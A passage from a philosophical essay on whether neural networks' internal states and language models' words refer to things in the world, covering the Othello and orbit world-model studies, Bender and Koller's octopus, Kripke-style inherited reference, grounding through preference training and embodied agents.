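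These classifiers were themselves small neural networks. Simpler ones, which only took weighted sums of the internal activity, did badly at telling black discs from white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that this was because the transformer represents a disc as belonging to either the player whose turn it is or the opponent, so a black disc changes category after every move. When they had the simple classifiers distinguish "mine" from "yours" instead of "black" from "white", accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to as much as 99.6 per cent. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the search with seven types of language model and also reported evidence that they represent the board internally.

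Both sets of results can be right because the studies tested different things. Li and Nanda asked whether the network contains a board and uses it to choose moves. Vafa and colleagues asked whether the network relies on that board when it learns something new from a few examples. Nanda and colleagues also found that the network doesn't always need the whole board. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes works out the legal moves before it has finished computing the board, and it does so more often as the game goes on.

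Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why the network's internal board is generally accurate but better for some squares than others. Training directly corrects mistakes about a square only when that square affects which moves are legal now, because only those mistakes can make the next prediction worse. The network still learns something about the other squares indirectly, because the information may help with later moves and because it uses the same machinery at every point in the game, including points where those squares matter. They found that the network represents these squares less accurately, as this explanation predicts.

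Another experiment shows that a network can have a good internal map and still not use it when it learns. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometrical questions about 5,075 real cities, such as how far apart two of them are. The network never received the cities' coordinates, but it formed an internal map of the world. Park then added 100 imaginary cities in the Atlantic. After fine-tuning on questions about angles, the network could also answer the other kinds of questions about the new cities. After fine-tuning on distances, it could answer only questions about distances, and the new cities had not been added to the map. When Park included them from the start of training, they appeared on the map like any others. Park thinks a network may use a shared map to answer questions, while further training bypasses the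 map.

### From Kepler to Newton

Nobody had found anything like the Othello board inside the orbit network. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the network that Vafa's team had released and found that it didn't even have a good map of space. Vafa's team had rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values and treated each value as a separate symbol, so before training, the network represented neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. Training only partly fixed this. The best linear fit between the network's representations of the symbols and the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Gravity depends on distance, so a network without accurate distances could hardly work it out.

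Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler data, in which one planet circles a fixed star, and made three changes. First, they gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so nearby positions had similar representations from the start. This made errors build up quickly when the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, and the predicted planet often fell into the star or flew off to infinity. Second, they therefore added small random errors to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from its mistakes. Third, they limited how many past positions it could use.

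Two positions are enough in Newton's theory. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t and a(t) is the acceleration that gravity gives it, then over a short interval Δt:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms on the right continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last term adds the pull of the star. A network with a longer record of positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, without computing the force. Liu and colleagues looked for both the force and the parameters of the ellipse in weighted sums of the network's internal activity.

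| Quantity | R² with 2 past positions | R² with 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size, shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions because using many positions made it less sensitive to small errors. If the researchers had chosen between the networks by accuracy alone, they would have rejected the one that represents force.

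The result for force calls for some caution because any accurate network of this kind was likely to contain some trace of the force. Rearranging the equation above shows that the acceleration is a weighted sum of three positions, two of which the Newtonian network received and one of which it had to predict. Liu and colleagues also don't report editing the force inside the network to see whether its predictions change, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello board.

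In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) partly repeated Vafa's experiment. They trained a transformer of nearly the same size on pairs of orbiting bodies, then fine-tuned it with 25 correct forces per orbit. They scored how closely the predicted force directions matched the true ones, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a right angle. The basic network scored only 0.34, which supports Vafa's finding. A version that used positions relative to the star, and also learned how its internal states should change as a planet moved, scored 0.54. The researchers trained each network only once, but the results suggest that the failure depends partly on how the data is presented.

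In a separate test, Christou and colleagues also trained networks to output a planet's angular momentum, a quantity that stays constant along an orbit. This improved the predicted orbits, even though the networks didn't use that output to make their predictions. But the network that predicted positions most accurately was not the best at keeping angular momentum constant.

### Does the network have a symbol for force?

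Vafa's network probably has no symbol for force. It could predict positions without one, nobody has found one inside it, and fine-tuning didn't reveal one. The failed fine-tuning alone would not be enough to show this, because the Othello network and Park's network both contain information that they use in one task but don't use when they learn another. People can also talk about gravity, and be right or wrong about it, without being able to calculate the force on Mars.

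The probe's verdict also depends on the ontology that the researchers choose. Newton describes a planet by its position and velocity. Following Kepler, we could describe it instead by the size of its orbit a, the orbit's elongation e, the orbit's orientation, and the planet's angle θ from its closest point to the star. For a star of known mass, each description can be worked out from the other. But what is simple in one may be complicated in the other. For given masses, the force is proportional to:

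- in terms of distance: 1/r²
- in terms of the orbit: (1 + e cos θ)² / (a²(1 − e²)²)

A network that had learned Kepler's description perfectly might have great difficulty inferring the second formula from a few examples, and it would do badly on a probe that rewards simple functions of Newton's state. Its representations would still correspond to real features of the planet's motion, unlike Ptolemy's physical circles. A similar problem arose with Othello, where simple classifiers failed to detect black and white discs but succeeded once Nanda and colleagues tested for the network's own categories. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to specify a world model before the probe can test for it.

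So the probe tests whether a network reuses a particular ontology, which is useful to know but isn't the same as grounding. A network could fail the probe and still have symbols that refer, just as Kepler's word "Mars" referred to Mars although he had no theory of gravity. Passing the probe wouldn't establish grounding either. In Liu's data every star has the same mass and the planet's own mass plays no part, so an internal state that matches force matches acceleration equally well. Also, nobody could tell from the positions that the force is gravity, because electrical attraction weakens with the square of the distance too. Two oppositely charged bodies would follow the same paths if we ignore the energy they radiate.

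*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) offers a way to describe such networks without an all-or-nothing verdict. On this account, a system understands a property of a thing if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, stable principles connect the model to the thing, and the model supports reliable predictions. Understanding comes in degrees, and Freeborn thinks neural networks often have a "fractured" form of it, made up of locally reliable pieces that don't add up to a few general principles. This description fits the orbit network well. But a theory of reference has to explain the principles that connect the model to the thing. In Vafa's experiment, the researchers decided that a symbol stood for a distance from a star, and the network's training would have been identical if they had meant the numbers to describe charged particles.

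There is a stronger case that the Othello network has symbols of its own. Its internal representations of the squares carry information about the game and guide its predictions, and training shaped them because they did both. The distance problem is also less serious, because the moves fully determine the position in the game, whether or not anyone has a physical board. By contrast, a list of positions describes a planet only if it came from one.

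## Language models: do words learned from text refer?

The numbers in a simulated orbit describe a planet only because researchers decided they should. There is stronger reason to think that sentences about horses are about something, because most of the people who wrote them had dealt with horses or learned about them from others who had. But a language model that learns to predict such sentences is trained only on the text. Linguists and philosophers disagree about whether its word "horse" then refers to horses.

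### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that no system can learn meaning from text alone. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, on separate islands, who send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and gradually learns to predict B's replies. O then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

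O handles small talk easily, because the replies only have to fit the conversation. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what a coconut is, but the word appears in sentences similar to those about mangoes and nails. B often answered those messages by praising A's ideas, so O does the same, and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. O can't help, and A would have discovered the deception if the bear hadn't killed A first.

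The argument behind the story depends on two definitions. Form is any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation M, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to communicate. A second relation, C, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, the part that stays the same whoever uses it. The argument then runs:

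1. Learning meaning requires learning M or C, and both connect expressions with something outside language.
2. A language model learns only by predicting strings, so its training data contain only form.
3. Form alone doesn't carry enough information to work out either relation.
4. So a language model can't learn meaning.

The amount of text makes no difference, since O can listen for as long as he likes.

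The argument depends almost entirely on its third step, which Bender and Koller support with more examples. In one, a model reads all the correctly written Java programs on GitHub but never sees what any of them does when it runs. They say it would be absurd to expect this model to execute a program. They concede that real collections of code include unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the outputs it should produce, but reply that a learner could use these only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. That seems wrong, because a unit test is more text of the same kind, and working out what a program does is a good way to predict how the test ends.

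The concession matters less for words like "horse". A program's output is itself a string, so text can contain both the program and its output, but it can't contain the animals that "horse" refers to.

Bender and Koller also tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, which counts against the prediction that O's messages would eventually give him away. But it doesn't refute the argument about meaning, which covers only systems that learn just by predicting strings. Bender and Koller exempt systems whose training includes anything more, such as photographs or records of which conversations succeeded, so the argument doesn't apply to most current chatbots.

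They also mention that infants learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds after a few sessions with a live speaker, but not from television or radio. The experiment tested sounds rather than meanings, so it seems to be better evidence that infants need company than that they need referents.

### Inheriting reference from other speakers

O would fail if asked to pick the coconut out of several objects. But Putnam couldn't tell elms from beeches, and his word "elm" still referred to elms.

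Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen build on this point in a 2024 paper. They argue that a word's reference depends on its history in a community, not on what an individual speaker believes or can recognise, and that language models train on words that already have such histories rather than on bare shapes. If a model's use of a word continues that history, the word can refer to what it always referred to. They conclude only that these histories may be enough for a model's words to refer. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes a related argument by Steffen Koch, who applies Kripke's chains of speakers to models' use of proper names and some other terms.

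Kripke's chains also require each new speaker to intend to use a name as the previous one did. O easily meets this condition, since he is trying to pass for B. It is much less clear that a language model intends anything. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore need either a weaker condition than Kripke's or a reason to think that models have this intention.

Another objection is that a word's history doesn't generally explain its reference. The history of "water" explains why the word refers to H2O rather than Putnam's XYZ, but it doesn't as easily explain why the word refers to H2O rather than drinks. This is the qua problem again, and it affects human speakers as much as models.

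Inherited reference may also be too easy to get. When a photocopier reproduces a page about horses, the word "horse" on the copy refers to horses for the same historical reasons as the word on the original, yet the copier hasn't solved Harnad's problem. The argument from history is persuasive that a language model's words refer as part of public English, but so do the words on a printed page. It doesn't settle whether anything inside the model is about horses.

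### Meaning without reference

In a 2022 paper, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defend language models without trying to show that their words refer. They argue that a concept's meaning comes from its role among other concepts. On this view, a model partly understands what "horse" means if its internal states for horses, riders, hooves and hay are related in roughly the way a person's are. We would have to examine those states to find out, because knowing that a model was trained on text doesn't tell us how it organises what it learned.

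Words without referents are the best evidence for their position. People's understanding of "peekaboo-unicorn", for example, seems to consist of links to other words, and a model could have the same links.

But the view doesn't answer Bender and Koller on their own terms, because they define meaning as a relation to something outside language. It also doesn't solve the problem of reference that Putnam raised, because a permutation that exchanges cats for cherries preserves all the relations between the words. Piantadosi and Hill may well be right that models capture an important part of meaning, but that part doesn't connect "cat" with cats.

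### Training on human judgements

In the version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* published in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model's vectors, the lists of numbers it computes with, can be about things outside language. They require that an internal state carry information about a thing in the world and that a history of selection have given it the function of carrying that information.

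They think the first condition is easy to meet. Text carries information about horses because horses affected the people who wrote it. This connection is indirect, but most people can talk about enriched uranium even though their connection with it is also indirect.

The second condition is harder, because the immediate function of a language model is to predict the next piece of text. Their main argument concerns what happens afterwards. Developers usually train a model further on human judgements about its answers, for example by direct preference optimisation. A judge compares two answers to the same question, and the program adjusts the model to reduce this penalty:

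−log σ( β [ log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l)) ] )

Here w is the answer the judge preferred and l is the one it rejected. The model currently gives an answer probability p, and gave it probability p₀ before this stage of training. The constant β sets the strength of the effect, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Suppose the question is how many toes a horse has on each foot, and the judge prefers "one" to "two". At the start, p/p₀ is 1 for both answers, so the penalty is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of "one" and halves that of "two", then with β = 1 the penalty falls to −log 0.8, or 0.22.

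If judges prefer true answers, this kind of training strengthens whatever internal states help the model produce them. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states acquire the function of tracking facts about the world. A state can fail at its function and still have it, so a model that often gets things wrong can still refer. This gives them an account of how internal states can be wrong, which the argument from inherited reference didn't provide.

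The argument's weak point is that the formula contains the judge's choice, not the horse's foot. If every judge believed that horses had two toes, the same training would strengthen "two". An internal state that tracked what judges approve of would do at least as well as one that tracked horses. This resembles the dispute over the frog. Millikan could reply that developers rely on judges because judges are usually right, so the truth about horses helps explain why the state is there, as food explains the frog's signal. Neander looks at what a system responds to, and a text-only model responds only to text. It isn't obvious that the history favours one answer in either case, but the candidates are further apart here because approval and horses' feet are separate things rather than two descriptions of one object.

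In 2024 the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod raised a different objection, arguing that training on judgements is a small final step and models are impressive before it, so it would be odd if their words began to refer only at this step. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressiveness and reference are separate matters, since even simple animals have states that represent things. They also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can sometimes be enough for reference. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a network that keeps track of the situation can predict text more efficiently than one that memorises wordings. Their main example is the Othello network, which developed an internal board. They expect this to happen mostly in limited domains with strict rules.

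Some readers will find one consequence of their view hard to accept. Suppose one model went through both stages of training, another only predicted text, and by an extraordinary coincidence they ended up with identical weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that any states that refer in the first model because of human judgements don't refer in the second, although both models would answer every question the same way. Like Swampman, the second model could soon acquire a suitable history through further training.

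A commenter on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 summary objected by asking how a language model differs from an industrial controller, such as one that keeps a furnace at a steady temperature. Engineers also adjust the controller until its internal states guide it successfully. Perhaps those states do represent temperature. A defender of the account can accept this, since the account also holds that a toad's neuron represents things even though the toad understands little, but it makes referring seem a rather modest achievement.

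### Do words need intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words get their meanings on particular occasions from what speakers intend, and that language models have no suitable intentions.

Their central example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window", which could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat in the window, mistakes it for the animal and says the sentence. Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she is talking about a cricket bat. Most people would still judge that Sita said something false, so her intention seems to have fixed the meaning despite the surroundings and what her audience assumed.

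The same happens with pronouns. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses and either could own them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if nobody intended a particular reading, there is no fact about which one is correct. They extend the point to words that look unambiguous. Any string of sounds could belong to countless possible languages, and they argue that only a speaker's intentions settle which conventions apply. For example, someone who mentions "the boot" may mean footwear or part of a car, depending on which variety of English they are speaking.

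They allow one exception. If Sita overhears the sentence about the bat and repeats it without knowing which kind the speaker meant, the original speaker's intention determines what Sita reports. This exception rarely applies to language models, because a new sentence composed by a model has no single original speaker. The people who wrote the model's training text used "bat" in both ways.

A model's internal activity could determine which meaning of "bat" applies. When the model processes the word, this activity differs between a passage about caves and one about cricket, and the difference affects what the model writes next. If the activity during the cave passage is about animals, it seems able to determine the word's meaning as Sita's intention does. Anyone who denies that it can be about animals needs to explain how Sita's intention can be. Hattiangadi and Schoubye start with intentions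 that already have referents, so their account of words, much like Kripke's chains, doesn't explain how thoughts refer.

Their case for the second premise relies partly on too strong a claim, that models trained purely on text have no information about the things words refer to. Text indirectly carries a great deal of information about horses, including how many toes they have. Their doubt about whether models have beliefs and intentions is more serious, and it doesn't depend on what the training data contain. But it bears on whether a model asserts things, and representing something doesn't require asserting anything, since a toad's neurons can represent prey without the toad making an assertion.

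### Solving the problem or avoiding it

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models avoid the grounding problem by using text that people have already grounded. They compare two routes from a question to a set of statements about the world. On the human route, a person consults reliable texts and interprets them. On the other, the person writes a prompt, the model produces an output, and the person interprets that. If h is the person's situation, the model's route is sound when

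P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

A language model's answer is sound if every statement a reader takes from it is one that a well-informed person could have drawn from reliable texts. Otherwise the model has hallucinated. Reliable texts say that Bucephalus carried Alexander, so an answer that repeats this is sound, but one that adds that the horse was buried in Rome is not. A sound answer can still be false, because the reliable texts might all share a mistake.

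The framework also handles ambiguous prompts. A rider and a gymnast might both ask, "What is a horse?" Both sets of acceptable answers include that a horse can bear a person's weight, but only the rider's includes that it eats grass. A model that can't tell who is asking is safe only if it keeps to statements in both sets.

In this scheme, people also have direct experience of the world, which the model lacks. Floridi and colleagues conclude that any meaning in the model's output derives from people. But their description already assigns the interpretation of the output to the user, so it mostly assumes this conclusion. To support it, they would need to show that nothing inside the model has content before the user reads the answer, a claim that Coelho Mollo and Millière deny.

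People also depend on text that others have grounded when they talk about Bucephalus or quarks. Harnad accepts this, as long as they have grounded some other words directly. A learner with no direct grounding is like someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Harnad has also tried to explain why ChatGPT performs so much better than this comparison would suggest. One suggestion is that, over an enormous amount of text, the structure of what people say comes to resemble the structure of what they are talking about.

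Both sides hold that "horse" refers to something only if someone has dealt with horses directly. They disagree about whether each user of the word must also have dealt directly with at least some things in the world. The dictionary argument makes a strong case that a learner without any direct grounding wouldn't *understand* the words. It is less convincing about reference, because training might connect a system's internal state with horses even if the system understands nothing. Harnad would answer that reference without understanding isn't the interesting problem.

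### How much of the senses is in the text?

Several experiments have measured what a model can learn about perception from words. In a 2022 paper, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether text-trained models could connect a whole group of words with a simple world after a few examples. They showed models small grids typed out in digits, with one digit marking a position, and told them which positions counted as "left". They then asked about related words such as "right". They did the same with colour names and the numerical codes that computers use for them. Small versions of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, mostly failed, but GPT-3, with 175 billion, could often apply words that the examples hadn't covered.

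This resembles Armstrong's short key to the Linear A encyclopaedia. GPT-3 had learned from text how "left" relates to "right", and a few examples were enough to map the whole system of direction words onto the grid. The grid was also text, however, so the experiment shows only that such a model may need little extra help. It does not show that GPT-3 referred to directions in space before it saw the examples.

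In a 2024 paper, Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models to rate how similar pairs of stimuli were, using only descriptions of them. The stimuli came from six areas: pitch, loudness, colour, consonants, taste and the timbre of musical instruments. The models' ratings correlated with people's in all six. Their colour ratings reproduced the colour wheel, in which violet lies next to red although their wavelengths are far apart. GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, but this gave it no particular advantage with colours.

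Qihui Xu and colleagues reached a less favourable result in 2025, with a broader test. They used existing ratings of about 4,442 words, from one survey of 829 people and another of 3,500. The surveys covered qualities such as how pleasant a word's meaning is, how strongly people experience the thing by smell or touch, and how much they act on it with their hands or feet. The researchers put similar questions to versions of ChatGPT and to Google's models. The models' ratings matched people's best on qualities unrelated to the senses, less well on sensory ones and worst on those involving movement. Models also trained on images gave ratings closer to people's on qualities related to vision.

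The two studies are compatible, because comparing two colour codes is a much narrower task than judging how much people experience a horse through their legs. The models in both are several generations old, and a newer one might score higher simply because more people have written about riding. A low score wouldn't show that "horse" fails to refer, since someone blind from birth can talk about red, and most people who talk about horses have never ridden one.

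Rhee describes such partial knowledge in terms of a referential profile, the whole pattern of descriptions, memories, perceptions, feelings, inferences and habits of correction involved in using a word. He thinks it is misleading to picture reference as a single link between a word and a thing, because nobody can observe that link in another person. We decide that someone is talking about Paris because they distinguish the French city from the one in Texas, accept corrections and return to the same subject later. A model has no memories of Paris, but training can turn much of the rest of the profile into numerical relations. Rhee concludes that a model may have a form of reference that derives from human language.

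Since a profile has many parts, this suggests that models could refer to a greater or lesser extent. It also fits what researchers find inside them. In 2024, a team at Anthropic identified a pattern of activity in one of its Claude models that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, so the pattern was not tied to any particular string of letters. The pattern also affected what the model said. When the team forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

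But a profile doesn't explain what makes it a profile of Paris rather than of something else that would fit the same descriptions and inferences after a suitable permutation. Rhee says that grounding still comes from what people do in the world. His account is therefore a useful addition to theories based on causal history, because it describes what a system does with inherited reference, but it can't replace them.

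### Cameras, tools and bodies

The octopus now looks like a poor analogy for the systems people use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that acts, observes the effects and adjusts its actions in response. An agent built on a language model also includes a harness, ordinary code that runs the model repeatedly, lets it use tools and passes it the results. Many such models take images as well as text.

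This changes some of the arguments more than others. Bender and Koller's argument no longer applies, as they would agree. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can no longer claim that models have only text to go on, though they can keep their doubts about intentions. Floridi and colleagues also have more to explain, because an agent that runs a program and reads the error message learns something about the state of a computer that no person had written down. Harnad's test depends on how much such a system can do with the things its words name, so a robot that could reliably find, recognise and handle horses would be much closer to passing it.

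Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless argue that cameras and bodies are not necessary for reference, because a text-only model can meet both conditions through its training on human judgements. They argue that cameras and bodies are not sufficient either, and give CLIP as an example. It was trained only to match pictures with captions, so they doubt that its states have the function of representing anything beyond the pictures and the words. The same doubt arose about "ball" in the network that learned from one child's video.

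Coelho Mollo and Millière use SayCan, a robot from 2022, as an example of a body that adds nothing. Its language model divided a spoken request into simple steps, and a separate system moved the robot. Nobody adjusted the language model according to whether the robot succeeded, so its internal states had the same history as they had without the robot. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from combinations of images, instructions and movements. Some of these systems' internal states exist because they helped the robot do its task. Whether a robot succeeds at a task such as grasping a cup doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

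This seems right, and it also weakens the objection about pleasing judges. When developers train a model by running the programs it writes, the reward depends on whether those programs work. So the case that the model's states refer is stronger for files and functions than for horses, which appear in its training only through text and pictures.

Agents also make it harder to say what does the referring. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content belongs to the underlying model, to one part of the system or to the whole loop of model and tools over time. When an agent corrects itself during a task, the model's parameters often stay the same, because the harness only adds the new result to the model's input. Such a correction affects reference only if selection includes learning within a task as well as changes to the parameters, in which case "horse" might acquire a slightly different history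 in every conversation.

### One word, four accounts

When a model trained on text and human judgements writes "horse", the word has no referent under the strictest causal theories. Fodor's conditions require every other trigger of the symbol to depend on horses triggering it, but a trained text-only model would still write "horse" after "He saddled the" if every horse on Earth had died that morning. Dretske's condition also fails, because a horse is hardly ever present when the model produces the word. Only a causal theory that lets reference pass along a chain of speakers gives the expected answer, that "horse" refers to horses, and it relies on people who did meet horses.

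On the learning account, we would ask what could show the model that it had misapplied the word "horse". Text prediction penalizes a model only for writing something that people didn't write. If a million people called mules horses, the model would too, and nothing would count as a mistake. The case for reference is stronger for a system that takes images and keeps checking its answers. Suppose it calls an animal in a photograph a horse, enlarges the picture, detects the long ears and changes its answer to "mule". Buckner would see this as evidence that its concept is coming to refer to horses, because the system treats its earlier answer as an error even though the photograph hasn't changed.

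The result of the selection account depends on which part of the model's training we emphasise. Training to predict text favours states that indicate where people write "horse". Training on judgements of the model's answers favours states that lead to approved answers about horses, which are usually true. On Millikan's approach, this second kind of training probably makes the states about horses, but if we look only at what triggers them, they are more likely to be about text.

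On the ontological account, the model's internal category has to match a real one. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that it may not, because models learn so differently from people that their states could represent the world in partly or wholly alien ways. A single state might respond to horses, racing odds and the knight in chess, while another responded only to horses in nineteenth-century novels. If one state fitted horses fairly well, Lewis's preference for natural referents would favour horses over that mixture, but it would not help if the model used several overlapping states for the word instead. Nobody can tell from the model's fluent use of "horse" whether its category matches the real one, so researchers would have to find the states involved, change them and see whether the model's answers about horses changed while those about chess stayed the same.
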